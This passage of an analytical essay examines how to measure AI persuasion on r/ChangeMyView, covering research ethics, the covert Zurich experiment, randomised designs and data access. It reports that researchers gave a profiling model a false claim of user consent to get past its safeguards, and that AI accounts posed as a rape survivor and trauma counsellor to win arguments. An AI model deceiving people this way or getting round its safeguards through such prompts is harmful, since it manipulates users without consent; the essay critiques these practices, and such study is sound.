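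Persuasion is even harder to detect in elections, because they have no control group. On the same yes-or-no question, the open conversation moved support by 21 points. If one voter in a hundred had such a conversation, and all of them moved in the same direction, total support would shift by 0.2 points, too little to see in polls or results. If one in ten did, the shift would be 2 points, or less if the effect faded before election day or the other side also used AI. The experiments could therefore be entirely right about the effect of a conversation without anyone noticing that effect outside them.

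The lack of platform evidence for AI persuasion is a good argument against large total effects, but a weak one against the claim that AI is persuasive once people engage with it. Platform signals may be too coarse to detect an effect, but that gives no reason to believe in one. Coarseness also doesn't explain all the uncertainty. Someone whom an AI has half persuaded of a conspiracy theory, as in the experiment by Costello and colleagues, may not post about it, and analyzing more posts would not reveal the change.

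The AI accounts in the Zurich experiment reached a higher percentile than GPT-4o had in OpenAI's offline test, but the two percentiles aren't comparable, so the difference doesn't show that laboratory tests understate what AI can do. Linch notes the higher percentile and treats the experiment as more realistic than laboratory tests because its accounts lied, as a malicious operator would.

The rules of r/ChangeMyView also keep original posters engaged in the conversation, much as payment keeps survey participants engaged. In that respect the forum is closer to a survey experiment than to the everyday chatbot use that Velez and colleagues studied, so its high delta rates are compatible with the very small effect they found.

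## Ethics of observing and testing people without their consent

Velez and colleagues told participants in the basic-income experiment that they might encounter persuasive information, and the participants agreed to take part before using the chatbot. The original posters in the Zurich experiment did not consent. Neither did most other people whose deltas appear in research, but in most of those studies the researchers only read what was already on the forum.

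Arguments about this research often fail to distinguish four acts: counting signals that people leave in public, reusing an archive of old discussions, inferring personal traits from someone's posting history, and secretly trying to change someone's mind.

### Counting public signals

Researchers can count deltas by reading public threads. The original poster asked strangers to reply, so they can expect strangers to read the post. Publishing only totals is unlikely to harm anyone, but quoting a post is riskier because a reader could search for the quoted text and find the username and the person's other posts.

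The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, covers research that the federal government conducts, funds or regulates. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher either gathers information through intervention or interaction, or obtains, uses or generates "identifiable private information". Behaviour is private if people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording it. A delta on an open forum is not private, so under the rule a study that only counts deltas probably has no human subjects and needs no consent.

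Consent would also be hard to get. Tan and colleagues' main dataset has almost 70,000 participants, and many have presumably stopped using their accounts. Asking for consent could also distort the results. Suppose that 25% of OPs award a delta, and that 40% of them agree to be studied because the delta makes them look open-minded, while only 20% of the other OPs agree. The sample would then consist of 10% of all OPs who agreed and had awarded a delta (0.25 × 0.40), plus 15% who agreed and had not (0.75 × 0.20), so the researcher would report a delta rate of 40% instead of 25%.

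People who post in public may not expect researchers to read their posts. For *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics*, Fiesler and Proferes (2018) surveyed Twitter users and found that few had known researchers could use their public tweets. Most thought researchers should need consent, though their answers depended on who was doing the research and what it was about.

The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) first published ethical guidelines in 2002, and version 3.0, from 2019, covers big data, AI and every stage of a research project. Under the guidelines, researchers should judge each case in its context, so they can't assume that studying a post is ethical just because it is public. *AOIR ETHICS IN ACTION* (Zimmer, Vitak and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of Wikipedia, where research can expose the identity of anonymous editors even though anyone can read their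 edits.

Many researchers seem not to consider the ethics of studying people without their consent. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of the Reddit studies examined used a term such as "institutional review board", the American name for a research ethics committee. Even when a study has approval, the people studied may object. The same article describes a paper by Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University and her colleagues, who had ethical approval but retracted the paper after the community they had studied complained.

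Deltas add to the risk on r/ChangeMyView, which allows offensive views, because they often mark views that the OP has since given up or softened. If a researcher reveals who wrote such a post, that person could suffer for an opinion they no longer hold.

### Reusing archives

People can usually delete what they wrote on Reddit, but not from a dataset that researchers have already downloaded. Posts deleted after Tan and colleagues collected their data are still in the 2016 copy, unless later users of the data removed them. In 2026, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 play the part of original posters from that archive, a use that someone posting in 2014 could hardly have foreseen.

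Studying deletions sharpens the conflict, because a researcher who counts a deletion as a sign of a changed mind has to keep some record of a post that its author wanted gone. Often the researcher would need to store only the time of the deletion and a topic label, and could discard the text. But the researcher would need the text to find out whether the post was misleading or whether its author later argued the other side.

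The law gives users only partial control over their posts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, except where erasure would make research impossible or seriously impair it. Reddit's 2024 Public Content Policy requires companies that license its data to respect users' deletions and forbids them from using posts to identify people, but it doesn't cover copies that researchers had made years earlier.

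The forum's moderators told Retraction Watch that they are "very happy to provide data" to researchers, especially those who approach them first. They viewed OpenAI's use of a downloaded copy of the forum more favourably than the Zurich study. Their approval matters, but they can't speak for everyone whose posts are in the copy.

Archives of conversations with chatbots may be more sensitive than forum threads, because people write them without an audience. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) warns about personal disclosures in the transcripts that persuasion researchers publish. Wardle, Brown and Scales worked with public transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Agreeing to take part in that experiment is different from expecting strangers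 to analyse the conversation years later.

### Inferring personal traits

To write its personalised replies, the Zurich team used a model to profile each OP from their posting history. An OP who mentioned a local sports team in one forum and a college course in another had made both facts public, but few people would expect a stranger in a debate to have a profile combining them. The profile can do harm if it leaks or is wrong, since an OP who is profiled wrongly may receive an argument aimed at someone of another race or political leaning.

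404 Media reproduces the prompt for this model. It stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", although none had, and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. Munger argues that the researchers lied to the model to get around its safeguards. Whatever the motive, whoever wrote the prompt knew that consent was relevant to this kind of profiling.

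The GDPR is stricter about such profiles than about ordinary data. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs or ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. One exception covers data the person has "manifestly made public". Another covers scientific research with a basis in EU or national law and suitable safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. An OP who writes "I no longer support the death penalty" has arguably made that opinion public, but not the party allegiance that a model infers from their hobbies. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 also protects data that reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly. The regulation can apply to researchers outside the EU who monitor the behaviour of people inside it, so it may cover a Swiss team on Reddit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics*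 treats the balance between data access and privacy under such laws as an open question.

Under the Common Rule, inferring people's traits from their public posts might count as human-subjects research, because the definition covers studies in which researchers "generate" identifiable private information. The rule also requires federal agencies to assess which new analytic techniques can generate such information. Whether information about a Reddit user is identifiable depends largely on how easily someone could work out who is behind the username.

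Researchers who only observe people also use their histories, as covert persuaders do. Petruzzellis and colleagues tracked people from forum to forum but reported only group results, so the risk to any one person was much smaller. But better measurement often requires more intrusion. Eckles and Bakshy could correct most of the confounding in their Facebook study only by using data on what each person had shared before. A delta study would need a detailed file on every original poster to adjust for confounders equally well.

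### Covertly trying to change minds

Under the Common Rule, any communication with a person is interaction, and any manipulation of their surroundings for research is intervention, so an OP who receives a covert AI reply from a researcher is clearly a human subject. The rule doesn't ordinarily bind a Swiss university, but it is a useful standard for judging what the Zurich team did.

The team described its setting as an ethical one because people on the forum "ask for arguments against views they hold". This is the best point in its favour, since the posters had chosen to debate. But the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, so posters could reasonably expect to be arguing with a person. Nor did asking for counterarguments mean agreeing to let strangers invent a rape or a career in trauma counselling to win the argument.

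Some research with people, including certain brief and harmless interventions, is exempt from most of the Common Rule. According to *Exemptions 45 CFR 46 104*, a guide from the US Army's medical research command (MRDC), researchers can't use the exemption for these interventions if they deceive people about the nature or purpose of the study, unless those people agreed to the deception beforehand. They also can't use it if they have reason to think people will find the intervention offensive or embarrassing.

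For research on children, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) exempts observation of public behaviour only when the researchers "do not participate in the activities being observed". Counting deltas meets that condition, but posting arguments to earn them does not. In either case, researchers cannot tell from a username whether an original poster is 15.

A researcher who has no exemption can still ask an ethics committee to waive consent. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list four conditions from the 2009 version of the rule:

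1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
2. The waiver won't harm people's rights and welfare.
3. The research isn't practicable without the waiver.
4. Where appropriate, researchers give people more information afterwards.

Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily face in daily life. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that an AI posing as a trauma therapist would probably have failed this test, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. That may be true offline, but Reddit users often come across such stories, some of them presumably false, so an ethics committee could conclude that one more false story adds little risk. The condition about rights is harder to meet, because people can have a right not to be deceived even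 when the deception does them no measurable harm.

### Approval and aftermath in Zurich

Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that in April 2024 the researchers asked the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences to review a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. The committee called one of the project's four studies, which involved chatbots in online forums, "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

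The researchers later said the committee had approved their approach and agreed that getting consent beforehand was impractical. The university said the committee's assessments are recommendations that are not legally binding, and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. The team broke the forum's rules and did not tell the original posters about the experiment while it was running. According to The Decoder, the moderators also accused the team of adding personalisation without a new ethics review.

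The team's one planned safeguard was for a researcher to check every AI comment. But in the study plan that Munger quotes, the check could happen "before or shortly after" the comment appeared, so an OP might read a harmful comment before the researcher did. The comment 404 Media reproduces, in which the AI posed as a male rape survivor, evidently passed the check. Hurst admits that, as a committee member, she might not have foreseen such characters. Because a committee can't know in advance what a model will write, much of the ethical judgment in a study like this falls to whoever approves the individual comments.

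The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended. More than a month of discussion followed, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, before the moderators disclosed the experiment to the forum on April 26. The moderators filed a complaint with the university and asked it to block publication, saying that publishing the study would encourage other researchers to intrude.

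The university replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It also wrote that the project "yields important insights", that risks such as trauma were minimal, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The passage that the moderators published cited no evidence from the people who had read the comments.

The researchers defended the study on Reddit, arguing, as Ho reports, that "an unaware setting was necessary" because people who have consented to a persuasion study don't behave like people who meet a malicious bot. They also called their 10 to 15 comments a day negligible on a forum that averages 7,000. But the forum's comments are concentrated in few threads. If a thread has about 80 comments, as Monti and colleagues found for older political and social posts, then 7,000 comments a day come from about 90 threads. The released comments cover 1,515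 threads over four months, or about 13 a day. By this rough estimate, the accounts joined one thread in seven.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said it broke the site's user agreement. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The company said it hadn't known about the project, although a spokesperson told Research Live that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them.

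Within days, the researchers apologised to the forum, decided not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the dataset. The university said that it would investigate and that the committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The university does not appear to have published the investigation's outcome.

Hurst would waive consent only if the risk is low, no other method can answer the question, the knowledge is worth it, and researchers tell people as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission. The Zurich study does badly by these standards. OPs learned of it from the moderators, up to five months after reading a comment. The value of the knowledge is also a weak justification for deceiving them, because the experiment's design couldn't properly answer its headline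 question of whether AI persuades better than people.

### Whether an ethical treatment is enough

Munger argues that a field experiment is ethical if its treatment is, so researchers should choose treatments they expect to have good consequences. The other two parts of an experiment are the control and the measurement. The control usually involves doing nothing, which is almost always permissible, and the measurement raises the same concerns as any observational study.

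The rule has some appeal. Anyone may post a polite, truthful counterargument on r/ChangeMyView without getting readers' consent. If a researcher posts the same argument but randomly chooses which threads receive it, the randomization does not seem to harm anyone. The rule also explains what was wrong with the Zurich study without appealing to research ethics, since it would also have been wrong for a marketing firm to pose as a rape survivor.

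This argument works less well for persuasion than for Munger's own examples, such as reducing racist harassment, where researchers know which result they want. The Zurich accounts were set up to argue against whatever the original poster believed, so some of their successes probably moved people away from a true belief. One can reply that on this forum, having a view tested is good for the person who holds it, whichever side is right. That reply doesn't apply to a covert chatbot that argues against people's views when they have asked for something else.

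The rule also gives too little weight to measurement. Researchers who only observe a forum record what people would have written anyway. But if an AI account claims to have survived abuse, the original poster may respond by describing their own, and the researchers then hold a disclosure that they obtained with a lie. This violates Munger's rule only if everything that the treatment causes people to reveal counts as part of the treatment.

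### Harm to the community

Jaidka and Ahmed argue that the usual ethical rules, including consent, focus on individuals, while AI accounts can also damage a forum's shared norms. They suggest that future guidelines might require researchers to consult the community and disclose AI authorship, and might ban invented identities.

Even if every OP in the Zurich experiment had signed a consent form, the other challengers in those threads would still have spent time answering software. Manzoor's older data show about 11 challengers per post. At that rate, the 1,515 threads would include more than 16,000 appearances by people who were not the target of the experiment and whom an OP's consent wouldn't cover. Sen and colleagues draw a comparison with medical challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Those doctors also have to keep the infection from spreading to people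 who didn't agree to it.

The damage to the forum may outlast any one thread. Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its mission if they didn't. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told Ho that he had valued the forum as "a safe human place" and felt violated.

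So far, the evidence of lasting damage consists mostly of such statements. Researchers could check whether people posted less or awarded fewer deltas after April 2025, though they would find it hard to separate the effect of the experiment from that of the publicity. If members did become more suspicious, deltas from before and after the scandal aren't quite comparable, and the experiment has made the forum less useful to everyone who studies it.

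The members' trust was already misplaced while the bots were posting, and the disclosure allowed them to correct it. The disclosure was therefore not the only source of harm, even though people don't lose trust over a bot they never discover. If it had been, the most ethical course would have been to keep the bots secret forever.

A community's permission can't replace individual consent, however. Moderators are volunteers, and they can't accept the risk of distress on behalf of an abuse survivor who reads a false story. A strict veto would also let the moderators of an extremist forum block research into it. That would be a serious problem for observational studies, but it is much easier to accept for experiments that put AI accounts into the conversation, the kind the r/ChangeMyView moderators said they would have refused.

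### The argument from bad actors

The Zurich researchers' strongest argument is that malicious operators won't ask for consent, so a study that does may underestimate their influence. The threat is real. Jaidka and Ahmed cite reports of people using language models to write comments and create fake personas for covert influence campaigns, though some of those campaigns failed to gain traction.

Doctors don't infect people without their consent on the grounds that the disease is already circulating. The comparison with persuasion research is imperfect, because a volunteer's knowledge doesn't stop an infection, whereas knowing about an attempt at persuasion may well weaken it. Secrecy therefore has scientific value here that it lacks in a vaccine trial.

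That value justifies keeping some things secret but not others. Velez and colleagues told people that persuasion was possible but not what the chatbot would argue or when. *The Hidden Puppet Master (2026)*, a study of covert influence in conversations with AI, did not tell consenting participants about the AI's hidden incentive until the end. Sen and colleagues add that medical researchers should document their failed attempts to use other methods before they run a challenge trial. The Zurich team objected that consent-based studies are artificial, which is a reason to improve those studies before concluding that deception is the only option.

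Researchers can also study the covert campaigns that platforms catch. This adds no new deception, but it misses undetected campaigns and lacks random assignment.

### Using the results

The moderators wanted the results suppressed so that researchers would have nothing to gain from such a study. The researchers' decision not to publish partly achieved this, since they have no paper and no public credit. But months later, Horizons was still reporting their headline claim that the AI had been three to six times as successful as people. Without a full paper or the underlying data, nobody can check how much of that gap comes from the posts the team discarded, or correct the claim accordingly.

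Citing the abstract does little further harm to the OPs because it contains almost no information about individuals. A citation could still reward the researchers, but much less if it also explains how they obtained the figures and why the comparison is weak.

Jaidka and Ahmed defend using the released AI comments by arguing that ignoring such episodes doesn't reduce the risk, and that the comments show how covert AI accounts behave. Their study was exempt from ethics review because, they write, the data come from non-human accounts and contain no information that could identify anyone.

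That last claim is a little too strong, because the AI comments answer real people and sometimes repeat their words, so a search for a quoted phrase may lead back to the original poster. Jaidka and Ahmed themselves found that 46% of the comments refer to some identity of the person addressed. Many of these references are to broad groups such as teenagers, but some may reflect what the profiling model had guessed about the original poster.

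More useful analyses carry more risk. To find out whether the invented life stories won the deltas, someone would have to match each comment to its thread and read how the original poster responded. That would make the same people research subjects a second time, again without asking them.

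## Randomised and consent-based designs that keep the platform signal

In 2020, nearly four years before the Zurich experiment, Manzoor and colleagues began a randomised experiment on r/ChangeMyView without posting any arguments. To test whether a visible delta total helps a challenger win, they hid the totals of randomly chosen challengers and counted the deltas those challengers then received.

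### Hiding reputations at random

The experiment ran for ten weeks and covered 19,965 challengers who had already won at least one delta. The researchers sorted them into seven bands by past deltas and used moderator privileges to hide the totals of about half the people in each band. To an OP, a challenger with 60 deltas and a hidden total looked like someone who had never won any. DeltaBot restored a total whenever its owner won another delta, so the researchers' software checked every minute and removed it again.

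The outcome was each challenger's delta rate, meaning the share of the posts they answered on which the OP gave them a delta.

| Past deltas | Challengers | Effect of hiding the total, in percentage points | Approximate 95% interval | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 18,892 | −0.1 | −0.4 to 0.2 | not significant |
| 10 to 39 | 844 | +1.2 | 0.3 to 2.1 | +84% |
| 40 or more | 229 | −2.3 | −4.6 to −0.1 | −41% |
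| All | 19,965 | −0.1 | −0.3 to 0.2 | not significant |

Because assignment was random, skill can't explain these differences. But the percentages are less certain than they look, because Manzoor and colleagues formed the three groups after seeing the results for the seven bands, and put bands with effects in the same direction together. Individually, only the bands for 10 to 19 deltas and for 100 or more showed a significant effect, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for seven tests.

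The 84% is also a rise from a base of only about 1.4%. Challengers in that group won deltas on 5.8% of the posts they answered across both halves of the experiment. The two rates probably differ because the researchers averaged across people and counted anyone who answered no posts as a zero. If so, a veteran who noticed the missing total and stayed away for two months would have lowered the average even if OPs were no harder to persuade.

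Even so, the experiment is a useful check on the earlier instrumental-variable study of reputation. That study's estimate implies that hiding a delta total of 10 to 39 should have made accounts less persuasive, but it seems to have made them more persuasive. Reputation may help only above some level, but a researcher comparing AI and human accounts would be wise to give both the same delta total instead of adjusting for the difference afterwards.

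Another weakness of the design is that two challengers, A and B, often answer the same post. If an OP gives a delta to B because A's total is hidden, A's group loses a delta and B's group may gain one, so the measured effect is larger than A's loss. Manzoor and colleagues assumed this didn't happen. An AI study could keep most of this competition within one experimental group by randomly assigning whole posts instead of individual challengers.

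The researchers did not ask users for consent, but the forum's moderators agreed to the experiment and helped run it, and Carnegie Mellon University's ethics board approved it. The researchers argued that the benefits outweighed the possible harm, kept the experiment short, and planned with the moderators to share the findings with the community. They told users nothing false, although an OP could easily have mistaken a veteran for a newcomer.

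### AI feedback on peer reviews

A revised text can also serve as the outcome of an experiment, in this case one where the persuader, loosely speaking, was an AI system. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) worked with ICLR, a large AI conference where volunteer reviewers assess and score submitted papers. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 could send private comments on passages that were vague, unprofessional or already answered in the paper. The researchers randomly assigned 22,467 reviews to be selected for feedback and 22,364 to be controls.

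Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the controls. That comparison leaves out 3,521 selected reviews that got no feedback, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. Unlike the discarded posts in Zurich, these omitted reviews can't change the result much. Even if none of them were updated, the rate among all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so being selected raised the rate by at least 13 percentage points.

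The updates don't clearly show that the reviewers changed their opinions. One reviewer had complained that a paper didn't go beyond image classification. The system suggested two questions for the paper's authors, and the reviewer pasted them in almost word for word below the original complaint. The reviewer was either improving the wording or complying with the suggestion, and the opinion itself seems unchanged. Another reviewer had asked how a method performed on the Llama models. After being told that the paper already had results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. This reviewer presumably learned something, but only about what was in the paper.

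The scores are a better guide to what reviewers thought of the papers. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers in the feedback group edited at least one score, against 7.5% of controls, and the average change in scores did not differ significantly. A researcher who counted updates as changed minds would therefore find a large effect, even though there was almost no effect on scores. The system never saw the scores and was not trying to change them, so this result isn't a failure of persuasion.

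Reviewers knew that the comments came from a language model and that they could ignore them. *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* (2024), an advance notice, also said that the feedback would play no part in decisions about papers. But the conference's programme chairs could see it, which gave reviewers some reason to look cooperative. The trial shows that researchers can disclose an AI and still measure its effect on what people ordinarily do, but it can't show how people would have reacted to the same comments from an undisclosed AI.

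### A Zurich experiment with consent

A study of undisclosed AI arguments could ask people first and still use deltas. It might run like this:

1. With the moderators' agreement, researchers invite OPs to join as they submit a post. Volunteers accept that, at some point in the coming months, an AI that doesn't identify itself may argue with them, and that they will find out afterwards. This deals with the lack of consent among OPs, and lets researchers match deltas to survey answers.
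2. Before seeing any replies, each volunteer privately rates their agreement with the exact claim in the post, from 0 to 100. Researchers then have a starting point that doesn't depend on what the OP says in public.
3. An AI model and an experienced human challenger each write a reply to every post, within the same word limit and without inventing any personal history. (A study of what a flood of AI accounts could do would drop the limit.) If either can't answer a post, it leaves the study at this stage, before assignment, so the exclusion can't favour one side.
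4. Software randomly picks the AI reply, the human reply or neither. It posts the chosen reply after a fixed delay, from an account with a fixed delta total. This removes the differences in topic, effort, timing and reputation that made the Zurich comparison so hard to read. The posts that get neither reply show how many deltas OPs would have awarded anyway.
5. Researchers count every assigned post, including those that authors delete or moderators remove. They record deltas for the study's reply and for anyone else in the thread, so they can tell whether the AI produced an extra delta or took one from another challenger.
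6. Every volunteer rates the claim again when the thread goes quiet and once more several weeks later, whether or not they awarded a delta. This picks up silent changes, polite deltas and changes that don't last.
7. Researchers then tell volunteers which replies came from AI, correct any errors in them and let people withdraw their data. They report how many people withdrew from each group, because those who are embarrassed at having agreed with a machine may be the first to go.

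The debriefing comes late because an earlier one would bias the last survey. Volunteers have agreed to wait, but the other challengers in their threads have not, and they may spend hours unknowingly arguing with a bot. A notice on each participating thread would warn them, but it would also remind the OP that the next reply might be a bot, just when that reminder would most affect the result.

### What consent may change

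People who know they may meet an AI may try to spot it. If that makes them warier of every reply, delta rates fall for both AI and human replies, and the two can still be compared. If it instead helps them recognise AI prose, only the AI's delta rate falls, and the study understates how persuasive a hidden AI account could be. Researchers can ask volunteers at the end which replies they thought were AI-written, but shouldn't exclude those who guessed correctly, since being unpersuaded may have made them suspicious.

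I suspect this problem is smaller than the Zurich team feared, at least in a long study. Participants in the eight-week chatbot experiment seem to have barely noticed the covert persuasion, even though they had been warned. A forum may be different, because people there read arguments closely and already complain about bots.

The first rating could change behaviour too. Someone who has just put 85 on a scale may feel committed to that number, or may take the question as a hint that they should change it. Researchers can test this by asking only a random half of the volunteers for a first rating and comparing the two halves' delta rates.

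Finally, volunteers may be unusually open-minded or fond of AI. Deltas are public, so researchers can compare how often volunteers and other OPs award them to human challengers. If the rates differ widely, the result may not hold for the rest of the forum.

### Using surveys to correct delta rates

The surveys can also help researchers interpret deltas from people who weren't surveyed. Suppose 1,000 volunteers rate their views before and after, and the researchers count a move of at least ten points towards the challengers as a private change.

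| | View changed | View did not change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awarded a delta | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Awarded no delta | 100 | 650 | 750 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Two-thirds of the OPs who changed their view awarded a delta (200 of 300), and so did 7.1% of those who didn't (50 of 700). Call these shares a and f, as in the earlier model of how deltas come to be recorded, and let D be the share of posts with a delta in a larger sample that nobody surveyed. Then:

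share who changed their view = (D − f) ÷ (a − f)

If 15% of posts in the larger sample have a delta, the estimate is (0.15 − 0.071) ÷ (0.667 − 0.071), or about 13%.

The formula is usually safer than applying the survey's rates of changed views directly to the larger sample. In the survey, 80% of the OPs who awarded a delta had changed their view, as had 13% of the others, so the direct calculation gives 0.80 × 0.15 + 0.13 × 0.85, or 23%. This assumes that a delta, or the lack of one, indicates a changed view equally often in both samples, which fails if the arguments in the larger sample were worse and changed fewer minds. The formula gives a different answer because it assumes that OPs in both samples are equally willing to acknowledge a change, which fails if volunteers are more forthcoming than other OPs.

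Researchers should calculate a and f separately for AI and human replies. For example, AI and human replies might each persuade 5% of OPs, with 60% of those OPs awarding a delta. If the AI replies are more courteous, they might also receive polite deltas from 4% of unpersuaded OPs, compared with 2% for human replies. The AI's delta rate would then be 6.8% and the human rate 4.9%, although both are equally persuasive.

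Estimating such small rates also takes many surveys. If 700 unpersuaded OPs gave polite deltas 2% of the time, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 3%. With a delta rate of 5% and a at 60%, that uncertainty alone puts the share of changed minds between 3.5% and 6.8%. Survey answers are also noisy, since a person whose opinion is stable may choose 60 one day and 50 the next. Having some volunteers rate the claim twice before they see any replies would show how often this happens.

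### How many posts a study needs

Suppose AI replies really win deltas on 5% of posts and human replies on 3%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of posts needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.03, this gives 7.84 × 0.0766 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,500 posts per group. Distinguishing 4% from 3% would take about 5,300 posts per group. If the 5% and 3% are rates among OPs who read the reply, and a fifth of OPs never read it, the study needs about 1,900 posts per group instead of 1,500.

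The Zurich team's three groups had about 160 analysed posts each. With groups of that size, a study could reliably distinguish a rate of 3% only from rates of about 11% or higher.

Getting consent for 3,000 posts is the hard part. Manzoor's older data imply about 92,000 posts over six and a half years, or roughly 1.5 per OP. Signing people up and waiting for them to post again would yield very few posts, so OPs have to be invited when they post. If one OP in ten accepted, reaching 3,000 posts would take about two years at the forum's pace in those years, or eleven months at the roughly 90 threads a day suggested by more recent comment counts. Including the group that receives neither reply would increase both the number of posts needed and the time by half.

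The attitude ratings require fewer people. If changes in the ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 700 volunteers per group would be enough to detect a three-point difference between AI and human replies. But some volunteers will ignore the surveys, whereas researchers can see whether there was a delta for everyone.

### Getting the data from platforms

Anyone can count deltas on a public page. Other useful facts are harder to get, such as whether an OP opened a reply, whether the author or a moderator removed a post, and which accounts Reddit had hidden. Reddit presumably has records of these.

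Platforms now give researchers less access to data. Boutopoulou (2026) reports in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular transparency tool, a year later. In *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, Gardener (2026) summarises the findings of a British taskforce, which concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to access.

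In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to platform data. It applies to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), paragraph 12 of the article entitles researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, to data already public on the platform, in real time where technically possible. Under paragraph 4, researchers at research institutions can apply for non-public data. The regulator in the country where the platform is based decides, normally within 80 working days.

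Either way, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and study "systemic risks" in the EU. Those risks include harm to elections and civic debate, so a study of covert AI accounts arguing about politics has a good case for meeting the last requirement. A study of what deltas mean would also need threads on non-political topics, such as Taylor Swift or shoes, and the researchers would have to explain how those threads bear on a systemic risk.

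None of this applied to r/ChangeMyView until recently. The Commission designated Reddit on 31 August 2026, according to its press release *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, and Reddit has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. On the same day, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, with the same deadline. Researchers may therefore also be able to request data about ChatGPT conversations, though these are among the most sensitive records.

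Studies should not depend on quick access to non-public data. Regulators had received 49 applications for access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had not yet approved any, Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

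*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a rejected request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Goanta, Iamnitchi and a colleague applied on the day the portal opened, and learned almost four months later that the Irish regulator had rejected the application on five of seven criteria. They failed to prove that they were researchers because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers and data protection officers from the start. They also warn that a team may be unable to share the data it receives, which would prevent other researchers from checking the results.

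Article 40 gives researchers access to data, but it doesn't let them make Reddit assign replies at random. Platforms run their own randomised tests of new features, and Weller said researchers have asked for data on these. If a platform had tested an AI writing assistant on a random set of users, researchers might be able to tell from its records whether those users' arguments changed more minds, without running a new experiment.

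The consented study needs less data from Reddit. Moderators can say which posts they removed, volunteers can donate their own account data, and researchers can use the follow-up survey to ask volunteers whether they read the reply.
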